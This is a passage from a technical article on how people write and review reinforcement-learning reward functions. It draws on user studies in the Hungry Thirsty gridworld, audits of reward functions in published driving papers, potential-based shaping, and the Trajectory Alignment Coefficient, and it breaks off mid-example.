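To study how people reasoned, Booth and colleagues used thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in transcripts. They summarized every statement, using 990 short labels in all, and grouped these into 212 narrow themes and then ten broad ones. One of the narrow themes was "weighing state goodness." In 83 percent of sessions, the participant ranked the states from best to worst and set the rewards in that order.

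P25 arrived in this way at [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], the reward function whose optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink. After choosing the best and worst states, P25 reasoned that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, and so gave the higher of the two middle rewards to being hungry but not thirsty. This order has some logic, because an agent has to quench its thirst before it can eat, but the task metric gives no credit for quenching thirst. P25 rewarded a means to the goal as if it were valuable in itself, without considering how often the agent could collect that reward.

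Only 30 percent of participants mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would be in each state. Several participants caught errors in their own functions. P5 realized that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was excessive "because the agent knows it will be penalized on the way back" to the water. P23 saw that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food."

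P23 was right, yet wrote [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for exactly that state and fails when food and water are in opposite corners. P23 had also warned that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty makes the problem worse, and the penalty here is only 0.05, so P23 may have fixed only part of the problem. Someone who knows that rewards accumulate still has to calculate the total.

Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting accumulation was the main cause of invalid functions. The transcripts make this plausible but don't establish how strong the link is. Fourteen of the 30 people wrote functions that were valid in the hardest placements. Only about five of the 30 did not rank states, so at least nine or so of the people who ranked states still wrote valid functions. The paper doesn't give separate success rates for people who mentioned accumulation and people who didn't, and some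 may have thought about it without saying so.

A stronger reason to distrust ranking is that two functions can rank the states identically and lead to very different behavior. In the pair from Muslimani and colleagues that differed only in the second number, both functions put the four states in the same sensible order. A reader who checked only the order would have approved both, although agents trained on one of them hardly ate.

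Checking whether each number is positive or negative doesn't work either. As Knox explains, if every trajectory has the same length, adding a constant to all the rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Subtracting 0.3 from each of P25's numbers gives [−1.3, 0, −0.65, 0.7]. The agent now gets zero reward on most steps at the water, but its best policy is still to stay there and drink. A reviewer who had learned from P23 to look for a positive reward there would not find one.

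Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policies either. P20's [−5, 15, 5, 100] therefore has the same optimum as [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1]. The scale can still affect how well an algorithm learns, and some participants chose their scale for that reason. P25 had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important," which Booth and colleagues classify as folklore.

Knox suggests that the word "reward" may be part of the problem. In everyday use, people give a reward for something good, which makes it natural to ask how good each state is. Several other fields have a name only for the total, such as fitness in evolutionary algorithms and utility in economics. No one seems to have tested whether a different word would lead to better reward functions. Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Knox and Peter Stone found that non-experts were similarly short-sighted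 when they trained agents by giving them feedback.

### One gridworld and mostly students

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain, which had a clear task metric. Many real tasks have no such metric, which makes it much harder to say which reward functions are invalid. Nearly all the participants were students, and they had less than an hour. Professionals with more time might do better, but they also work with longer functions whose terms interact. We can't tell from the study which difference matters more.

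Later work adds less evidence than the number of citations might suggest. Muslimani and colleagues reused the gridworld and many of the reward functions from this study, so their results are not fully independent of it. *LiveTune* (2023), which introduces a tool for adjusting settings while an agent trains, also uses Hungry Thirsty as a test case. It attributes poor reward functions in this domain to wrong assumptions about where food and water are in relation to each other, which fits the gap between easy and hard placements. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites the study as a reason to doubt human intuitions about revising rewards. In its own tests, only four of 30 design choices for automated systems clearly helped, but that result concerns the design of the search, not how people read reward functions.

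Two other studies used different tasks. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, people tuned reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, but the study mainly compared people with and without a scoring aid. In Rani and colleagues' study, newcomers got about half of their reward tables wrong in tasks without loops, so their errors must have had a cause other than the chance to collect a small reward forever.

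### From writing reward code to reviewing it

Participants in Booth and colleagues' expert study wrote reward functions and could see how agents trained on them behaved. They did not check one another's functions. A reviewer who reads code before training neither writes the function nor sees a trained agent's behavior, so the writers' 53 percent failure rate does not directly measure how many flaws a reviewer would miss.

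The habit of ranking states probably carries over from writing reward functions to reading them. Reward code makes ranking easy because a reader can compare the weights at a glance, but the code doesn't show how many times an agent will collect each reward. Readers also don't have the map of the agent's movements that writers had. If an agent sat at the water all episode, the writer could see this on the map and revise the function. Many writers submitted invalid functions even with this help.

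Muslimani and colleagues' results also support this. Their participants, who saw no training results, made the kind of errors we would expect if readers share the writers' habit. This does not prove that ranking caused the errors, because some participants may have found the comparison too complicated and guessed.

An author's explanation could make this problem worse. P25's account of the four numbers sounds sensible, and a reviewer who also thinks in terms of good and bad states would have little reason to object. It may be safer for reviewers to predict what the agent will do before they read why the author chose the weights.

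A second person could still catch things that the author misses. The author has to find numbers that help an agent learn quickly, often under time pressure, while the reviewer only has to ask whether the best policy under those numbers is the intended one. The author can also be misled into trusting the function because the agent did well in the one layout they tried. A reviewer who hasn't seen that agent may more readily imagine other layouts.

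Different people also notice different things. If each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of bringing up accumulation, as in the expert study, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one reviewer does so is 51 percent with two reviewers and 66 percent with three. These figures probably overstate how many flaws reviewers would catch, because P23 brought up accumulation and still submitted a flawed function. Reviewers from the same research group may also miss the same things.

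Asking reviewers to consider how rewards accumulate might help more than adding reviewers, although none of these studies tested that. The newcomers in the study by Rani and colleagues succeeded at matching reward tables to videos, which suggests that people can add up rewards when they have a particular trajectory in front of them, at least in simple tasks. They may rank states instead when no one has given them a trajectory.

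*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes that people identify what they want to achieve and how to measure it, then state preferences from which a procedure calculates the weights, so no one has to decide whether being hungry but not thirsty is worth 0.3. A reviewer of existing code still has to judge the numbers its author chose. The most direct way to test them is to pick a behavior the author would not want, such as staying at the water, and compare its return with that of the intended behavior.

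## Adding up weighted terms over whole behaviors

A reviewer can make this comparison on paper before training. They list a few behaviors the agent could settle into, estimate each one's return from the reward code, and check whether the returns rank the behaviors in the order people would want. For most tasks, the list should include doing the job properly, doing nothing, failing early, and repeating a loop that keeps earning a small reward. Knox calls looking for mismatches between the two rankings the most powerful method he knows for finding misalignment in a reward function.

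The arithmetic can be simple. In one of Knox's examples, a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 if it crashes. A car that makes progress for four steps and then crashes has a return of 3, which is higher than the return of 0 for a car that stays parked. A reader who judged the two numbers separately would see nothing wrong, because both have the right sign.

Sometimes the reviewer can describe in words what the return measures. If a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the return is its negative travel time, and the best policy is to arrive as soon as possible. If it gets 1 for each move toward the goal and 0 for any other move, the return is the number of moves toward the goal. The robot can raise that number forever by stepping back and forth, as long as it never arrives. A designer could instead give 0 for moves toward the goal and −1 for all others. That works,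 but Knox asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer was wrong about which moves lead to it.

### The break-even distance in Hungry Thirsty

P23's reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], is a good test of the method because Booth and colleagues calculated where the function works and where it fails. The agent can stay at the water and drink, which earns b = 0.5 per step, or it can travel between the water and the food, eating until it becomes thirsty.

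To estimate what traveling earns, suppose the food is k steps from the water. The agent walks k steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty, and earns b on each. It then eats. Since it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step, it eats for 10 steps on average and earns about d on each. Finally it walks k steps back, hungry and thirsty, and earns a on each. The average reward per step is

(k·b + 10·d + k·a) / (2k + 10)

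For k = 3, this is (1.5 + 10 − 0.15)/16, or 0.71, so eating is clearly better than staying at the water. For k = 9, it is (4.5 + 10 − 0.45)/28, or 0.502, which is almost a tie.

The formula assumes that the agent always reaches the food before it becomes thirsty. On the nine-step route, most trips fail because the agent becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back. The third column below includes those failed trips, the step spent drinking, and the lower reward on the step when the agent becomes thirsty while eating.

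| Steps from water to food | Eating, simple formula | Eating, with failed trips | Staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.502 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The agent earns more by eating when the food is nearby, but more by staying at the water when the food is far away. Booth and colleagues found the same switch when they solved for the optimal policies. The hand calculation is approximate because it ignores discounting and the 200-step limit, and it assumes that an agent can't become thirsty on the step when it drinks. Without that last assumption, staying would earn about 0.45 per step, which is still more than eating earns on the long route.

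A reviewer can also set the two averages in the simple formula equal and solve for the distance at which they tie:

k = 10(d − b) / (b − a)

For P23's function, this gives 9.1 steps, though failed trips make the true distance shorter. The formula shows effects that are hard to see in the four numbers. Raising b shortens the break-even distance because the agent gains less by eating and loses more on the walk back. A harsher penalty for being hungry and thirsty also shortens it, so a designer who tries to keep the agent out of that state makes leaving the water less worthwhile. The reward c has no effect in this approximation.

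The same formula applies to two reward functions that practitioners had to compare in the study by Muslimani and colleagues. The break-even distance is 10 steps for [−5.0, 0, 3.25, 5.0] and 5.4 steps for [−5.0, 1.5, 3.25, 5.0]. Agents trained on the first function did far better, but its longer break-even distance may not fully explain why. Under both functions, eating earns more than staying when food is three steps away, so the agents' failure under the second could be partly a failure to learn.

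Booth and colleagues used a cruder version of this check to select functions for their computational experiments. They excluded any function in which b was at least as large as both c and d, since the agent then gains nothing by leaving the water.

### Weighing a certain outcome against a gamble

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. This ranking is correct, but the car can only choose whether to drive, not whether the drive succeeds. As Knox shows, driving with a 90 percent chance of success has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than parking. Under this reward function, driving remains the better choice until more than one trip in six ends in a crash, a far higher risk than most people would accept.

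Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this comparison into a general check. The *indifference point* is the probability of success, p, at which the gamble and the certain outcome are worth the same:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at that point:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

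In the example, this is 50/10, or five successes per crash. The reviewer can then compare that figure with the risk people actually accept.

Knox and colleagues applied the check to a reward function that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 on every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing covers about 20 meters in four seconds, which is 20 steps. The three returns are:

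- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- waiting until the 20-second time limit: −100 × 0.01 = −1

The ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about five successful crossings per crash. This function gives a car that crashes once every 110 meters the same reward as a car that never starts driving.

Comparing gambles can also reveal a poor measure of progress. Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it covers. A car that always stops halfway then has the same expected reward as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the second car for their own commutes, so equal steps of progress should probably not earn equal reward.

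### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten in detail and asked their authors for missing information. Failing any of the first four checks below indicates a problem with the reward function, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

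| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Eight of the ten papers used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed a safety guarantee. |
| Wrong order of preference | Seven of nine functions gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. |
| Too much tolerance for risk | The other two favored driving over parking unless the car crashed more than once every 0.11 km or 1.02 km. |
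| Loopholes | There were no blatant cases, but one racing agent kept to the center of the track when a better line was available. |
| Missing outcomes | They gave an example, not a count: without a term for passenger comfort, a car may accelerate and brake harshly. |
| Redundant terms | They again gave an example: penalties for collisions and for repair costs both count damage to the car. |
| Trial-and-error design | As noted earlier, all eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. |
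| Incomplete specification | Nine of the ten papers left out details of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode. |

The second and third checks cover nine functions because cars could not collide in the tenth task. A reader needs the missing details to calculate a return. One first author did not know how long a time step lasted in simulated time, and another could only say what the discount factor probably was.

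Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine functions would favor driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. They caution against judging one of the nine, which was for a racing video game, by real-world standards.

The seven functions that rank a crash above parking do not necessarily make crashing the optimal policy, because all nine give the highest return to a completed drive. The wrong order does harm when the car cannot drive reliably, because if even a crash earns more than parking, driving maximizes the return no matter how often the car crashes.

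Designers might defend a small crash penalty on the grounds that it helps the agent learn, since an agent that crashes constantly at first may respond to a large penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but argue that a designer could start with a better policy, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward function would reflect the risk people are willing to accept.

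The returns in this audit are estimates. Knox and colleagues often assumed a one-kilometer route and did not discount later rewards. They expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same broad conclusions, and most of the margins are wide enough to support that. Their appendix also has at least one error. For a 2019 reward function by Cai and colleagues, it lists a return of −515.71 for a crash, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure fits the published result of 1.02 km per collision.

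The audit is good evidence that a structured review can find flaws in published reward functions with very little arithmetic. It doesn't show how many flaws the checks miss, or how much the checks would help an ordinary reviewer. The auditors were specialists who had the authors' help, and they didn't compare their results with what people found when reading the same functions without the checks.

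### Bonuses that cancel and bonuses that accumulate

Shaping was one of the most common problems in the driving papers, but a reviewer can verify from the code that one kind is harmless. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the reward it adds for a move from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the *potential* of state s.

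*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) presentation of that paper, gives a small example of what goes wrong otherwise. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, and the goal is just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. With no discounting or time limit, it can accumulate unlimited reward this way.

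Real learning agents have done the same thing. Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

The designer can turn Klassen's bonus into potential-based shaping by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a forward move still adds 3, but a backward move now subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

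The same cancellation works for any route. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent can't change Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it starts. The other remaining term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks toward zero on an endless trajectory if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer can remove that term by giving the final state a potential of zero. Shaping then changes the expected return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. As Klassen notes, this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

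To confirm that code has this property, a reviewer should check four things:

- The potential depends only on the state, not on the action or the route taken.
- The code subtracts the old potential on every step, including steps on which the agent moves away from the goal.
- The discount factor in the shaping formula matches the one used to calculate the return. If γ is 0.99 but the code adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a gain of 3 now outweighs a loss of 3 on the next step, which counts as only 2.97.
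- States that end an episode have a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent may gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may change which policy is optimal. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, but a reviewer would have to compare returns there to show this.

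Even correct potential-based shaping can't fix a flawed reward function. If it were added to P23's function, the agent would still stay at the water whenever the food was far away. Knox therefore recommends writing the true reward and the shaping as separate functions, so that a reviewer can check whether the true reward ranks behaviors correctly and whether the shaping cancels out.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling. This should make the reviewer's job easier, because the exact weight on each term matters less.

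### How the same weight can dominate or disappear

Reviewers can learn little from a weight in reward code unless they know how often the term applies. Three of the driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined subtract 10 for a collision, but the penalty has a very different effect in each.

| Function | Other rewards | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | −0.01 per step, 1 on arrival | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
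| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | up to 4.9 per step | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Min and colleagues, 2019 | up to 1 per step, plus small lane-change and overtaking terms | about 670 | 0 | about 1,355 |

In the reward function by Isele and colleagues, the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for 1,000 steps of delay. In the one by Chen and colleagues, a car driving at the best speed gains enough reward to offset the collision penalty in about a fifth of a second. Under the function by Min and colleagues, this takes a third of a second if the simulator runs at 30 steps per second, as Knox and colleagues assumed. At one step per second, it would take ten seconds with the same reward code.

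The reward function in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is even more lopsided. It gives 1 for each meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. By Knox and colleagues' definitions, wrecking the car cancels 0.02 millimeters of progress.

A reviewer can also start from an acceptable risk of collision and calculate the penalty it requires. Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk teenage drivers implies roughly 2,000 km per collision. Isele and colleagues' reward function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to make parking the better choice for any car that crashes more often than that. However, some learning algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range, which can shrink a penalty this large. Knox gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If the algorithm clips both to between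 −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision is only as large as the reward for arriving.

The episode's time limit does not appear in the reward function, but it changes how often a car can crash before waiting has the higher return. Isele and colleagues allowed 20 seconds for ordinary crossings and 60 seconds for those where something blocked the car's view. With the longer limit, waiting until time runs out has a return of −3 instead of −1. If a crossing still takes four seconds, the two choices have equal returns when about one trip in three ends in a crash, rather than one in six. With a limit of more than 202 seconds, even a certain crash would have a higher return than waiting.

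**Early termination.** When an agent earns reward on most steps, ending the episode early acts as a penalty. Under the CARLA function, a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometer route loses the 500 points it would have earned on the rest, which discourages crashing far more than the damage term does. If most steps are penalized instead, ending the episode early can increase the return. Suppose each step gives −1, a crash gives a further −10, and the goal is 50 steps away and gives no reward. Crashing on the first step gives a return of −11, while reaching the goal gives −50.

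Knox illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ with an agent that can choose between two endless loops. One gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The first loop is better if γ is below 0.5, because a reward of 2 on the next step is then worth less than 1 now, and the second is better if γ is above 0.5.

The discount factor also affects whether the bicycle with the flawed bonus will reach its goal. Riding straight there earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 before discounting. With γ = 0.99, this ride is worth about 103 and endless looping about 51, so the best policy is to go to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the ride is worth about 106 and looping about 501, so the best policy is to loop. A designer who raised the discount factor this way to make the agent more far-sighted would introduce a fault without changing the reward code.

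To judge how far ahead a discount factor reaches, Knox suggests calculating how long it takes for a reward to lose 90 percent of its value. With steps of 0.1 seconds, which are common in driving simulators, this takes about 2.2 seconds for γ = 0.9, 23 seconds for γ = 0.99 and 230 seconds for γ = 0.999. One of the ten driving papers, by Liang and colleagues, used 0.9, so a collision a little over two seconds away counted for a tenth of its full penalty.

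Reviewers should also ask what role the discount factor plays. Knox distinguishes a discount factor that defines the task, and so determines which policy is best, from one that an algorithm uses to make learning more stable. He recommends no discounting in the definition of tasks that have a natural end, partly because discounting makes returns harder for people to read. The algorithm may still use a factor below 1 when it learns, in which case it makes sense to calculate returns with and without discounting and see whether the ranking of behaviors changes.

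### Behaviors missing from the list

This method compares only the behaviors that a reviewer thinks of. In all nine driving functions, a successful drive has a higher return than a crash. A reviewer who compared only those two behaviors would have approved all nine functions, but adding a parked car to the comparison reveals flaws in seven.

The bicycle example shows how easily a list can fall short even when it includes a loop. With no discounting and a limit of 200 steps, looping to the end earns 100, riding straight to the goal earns 106, and looping for 196 steps before riding to the goal earns 98 + 106 = 204. An agent that can tell how much time is left therefore has good reason to delay, but the bonus would seem safe to a reviewer who treated looping and arriving as alternatives.

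For a task as small as Hungry Thirsty, value iteration solves this problem by searching for the best policy directly. In larger tasks, a team can add to the list after training. Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of an undesirable behavior that the agent has learned, then changing the trajectory just enough to remove that behavior and estimating the return again. If the return falls, the reward function probably has a loophole. A reviewer working before training has to imagine these behaviors or borrow them from similar tasks.

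Some comparisons are also hard because people disagree about which behavior is better. Knox and colleagues compared a crash with a parked car because they presumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. A slow, comfortable trip and a fast, jerky one may be much harder for a reviewer to rank. One solution is to have someone who knows the task rank a set of recorded trajectories, then use software to check that ranking against the returns.

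## Testing reward code against ranked examples of behavior

Reviewers can automate part of a reward review by testing the reward code against a ranking of recorded trajectories. Someone who knows the task ranks the trajectories, the reward code gives each one a return, and a program measures how well the returns match the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues call this measure the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Practitioners comparing two Hungry Thirsty reward functions picked the better one far more often when they could see the coefficient than when they only read the code.

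### How the coefficient works

The calculation has three steps:

1. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst. The set can also include gambles, such as a 90 percent chance of arriving safely and a 10 percent chance of crashing.
2. A program runs the reward code on the same trajectories and ranks them by return, using the expected return for a gamble.
3. The program goes through every pair that the person compared and checks whether the code prefers the same one.

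A pair is *concordant* if the person and the code agree on which is better, and *discordant* if they disagree. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

Here P is the number of concordant pairs and Q is the number of discordant pairs. X₀ counts pairs that tie only in the code's ranking, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for opposite rankings. If there are no ties, it equals the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs.

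Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with four items from Knox's driving example: a successful drive, staying parked, a crash, and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of success. The reward function in that example ranks the gamble above staying parked, although most people would prefer to stay parked. The four items form six pairs, and only this one is discordant, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

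Ties lower the coefficient too. Suppose the code gives 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. The gamble is then worth 0.9, while parking and crashing tie at 0. Four pairs are concordant, one is discordant and one is tied only in the code's ranking, so the coefficient is 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

Every pair counts equally toward the score, however much it matters. If the code ranked staying parked above a successful drive and got the other five pairs right, it would also score 0.67, but the optimal policy would be never to move.

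The test only has to run the candidate reward code on recorded states and actions, so it does not require training a policy under that reward. Testing 12 trajectories of 200 steps takes 2,400 evaluations. The same recordings work for the next candidate as long as they contain every variable that the new code uses.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for endless trajectories, the coefficient stays the same if a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number or adds a constant to each. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting state or distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse a pair's ranking because it subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return. For example, if two trajectories have returns of 10 and 8 and their starting states have potentials of 5 and 0, the shaped returns are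 5 and 8.

### Choosing between two functions with a score

The 11 practitioners who compared Hungry Thirsty functions by reading them also made choices under two other conditions. In one, they saw each function's coefficient. In the other, they saw both the coefficient and a plot with a line for each trajectory, connecting its place in the expert's ranking to its place in the code's ranking.

| Information shown | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Mean time (presumably seconds) |
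|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Most participants liked the version with the plot best. One said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not." Two liked the coefficient-only version least because a single number left out too much detail.

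In the signal-detection model used earlier, 93 percent accuracy on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, up from 0.55 for reading alone. A reviewer who rejects 20 percent of sound functions would catch about 89 percent of flawed ones, up from 38 percent. This estimate makes the same assumptions as before and also assumes a ranking as good as the one in the study.

That ranking was unusually good because it came from the task metric, which also determined the better function in each pair. A participant could therefore do well by picking the function with the higher coefficient, without reading either one. The experiment is good evidence that people use a helpful score when they have one, but weaker evidence that the score helps them understand reward code. Even so, 91 percent said one of the two assisted conditions was best for understanding it.

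A human expert may make mistakes or care about things that the task metric leaves out. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants.

The times in the table also exclude the time spent making the ranking. Participants took about five and a half minutes less with the coefficient than without it, and an expert might need longer than that to watch and rank 12 trajectories. The ranking is more worthwhile if a team can reuse it for many candidates.

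### Tuning eight weights for Lunar Lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which a person supplied the preferences. The test uses Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms: changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the side and main engines, crashing, and landing safely.

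One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any rewards or other numbers. Participants watched 15 of these pairs, chosen at random, and read descriptions and pseudocode for the eight terms. They then chose weights to match the expert's preferences, and could adjust them until they were satisfied.

The researchers randomly divided 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or PhD, into two groups. Both groups saw the return of each trajectory in every pair, updated after every change to the weights. The six people in one group also saw the coefficient. No one trained an agent during the session. Afterward, the researchers trained agents on each person's final weights and tested them on 125 landings, counting a landing as successful if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

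The average success rate was 0.20 in the group without the coefficient and 0.63 in the group with it. The first group adjusted the weights 50 times on average and the second 44 times. People who saw the coefficient also reported a lower workload, 2.8 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale. The individual results varied far more than the averages suggest:

| Group | Final coefficient | Landing success | Adjustments |
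|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 0.68 | 0 | 8 |
| Returns only | 0.61 | 0 | 21 |
| Returns only | 0.24 | 0 | 79 |
| Returns only | 0.41 | 0 | 54 |
| Returns only | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.42 | 0 | 16 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
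| Returns and coefficient | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |

The people who saw only returns could have checked each pair and counted how many were in the right order. Yet four of the five chose weights under which agents never landed on the pad. Changing one weight can change 30 returns, so without a tally it is hard to tell whether the new weights are better overall. The final coefficients averaged 0.52 in this group and 0.68 in the other, as we would expect if people had trouble keeping track. If so, a review tool should count and list the disagreements as well as print the returns.

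Eleven people are too few to establish this. The control group's average of 0.20 comes entirely from one person, and a second person with the same result would have doubled it. If we count participants as successful when their agents landed more than half the time, four of six succeeded with the coefficient and one of five without it. Random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 18 percent of the time. The researchers compared the ranks of the success rates, testing only for an improvement, and got p = 0.042.

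The group with the coefficient also rated its experience in reward design slightly higher, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 5.0. That difference was not statistically significant, but with a sample this small, a real difference could easily be missed.

The table also suggests that the coefficient is only a rough guide to how well training will go. Agents trained with one participant's weights never landed, even though those weights scored 0.68, higher than the 0.62 of another participant whose agents landed every time. Both participants had chosen −1 for distance, 1 for leg contact, −10 for crashing and 10 for a safe landing. But the first participant penalized tilt ten times as heavily as the second and subtracted 0.1 for every step on which an engine fired. At that rate, firing the main engine for 100 steps cancels the reward for landing, which may be why the agents never landed.

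The default Lunar Lander reward also scored just 0.62, although agents trained on it landed on the pad in every test. The researchers then had software fit weights to the expert's preferences. The ten resulting functions scored between 0.81 and 0.88, but agents trained on them landed on the pad only 70 percent of the time on average.

One possible reason is that the expert also compared failures with each other, for example preferring a quick crash to one that wasted fuel first. The coefficient gives such a pair as much weight as a comparison between a landing and a crash. Another reason is that the coefficient doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward. The participant who scored 0.73 rewarded only safe landings, setting the other seven weights to zero, and agents trained on that sparse reward landed 17 percent of the time.

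### Rejecting candidates before training

An automated system can use the same idea to decide which candidate reward functions to train on. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system in which a language model writes one reward function and then revises it. CARD does not need people to rank the trajectories because it only ranks every successful trajectory above every failed one.

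In the first round, CARD has no examples of behavior to test against, so it trains an agent and stores its trajectories. From then on, it runs each revised function on the stored trajectories before training. Sun and colleagues call a function *order-preserving* if the lowest-scoring success still scores higher than the highest-scoring failure. In practice, CARD accepts a function that orders more than 80 percent of the comparisons correctly. If a function fails this test, CARD skips training and sends the language model the rate at which successes outscored failures and details of two trajectories.

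On a door-unlocking task, the first revision made no difference. For the second, the language model used this kind of feedback and added a large reward for completing the task, among other changes, and the success rate rose considerably. Such a reward is often sensible, but it makes the check easy to pass. The reward goes to every stored success and no stored failure, so the check may no longer detect problems in the other terms.

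CARD compares the average reward per step instead of the return. Many episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds, so failed trajectories are often longer and can accumulate more reward. Averaging corrects for length, but it can hide a flaw. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a successful 50-step attempt and 0.5 per step for hovering near the goal for 500 steps. Success has the higher average, so the reward function passes the test, but the total rewards are 50 for success and 250 for hovering. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are about 40 and 50, so an agent that maximizes return will prefer to hover.

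Sun and colleagues got their best results on three tasks when the language model received every type of feedback, including feedback from this check. That comparison does not show how many of the rejected functions would have worked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that CARD used about a tenth as many training steps as similar systems and performed worse, though by less than the difference in training would suggest. Most of the saving came from training on one candidate per round instead of eight, so the value of the check itself remains unclear. The same paper describes a system for the racing game Gran Turismo that ranks candidates by how well they fit earlier preferences and trains only on those that fit best.

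### An exploit missing from the examples

A perfect coefficient guarantees agreement only on the trajectories in the set. Consider an invented delivery robot that gets 10 for delivering a parcel and 1 each time it picks the parcel up, and loses 0.1 on every step. An episode ends on delivery or after 100 steps. A reviewer collects four examples and ranks them in this order:

| Behavior | Steps | Return without discounting |
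|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel quickly | 20 | 10 + 1 − 2 = 9 |
| Delivers the parcel slowly | 40 | 10 + 1 − 4 = 7 |
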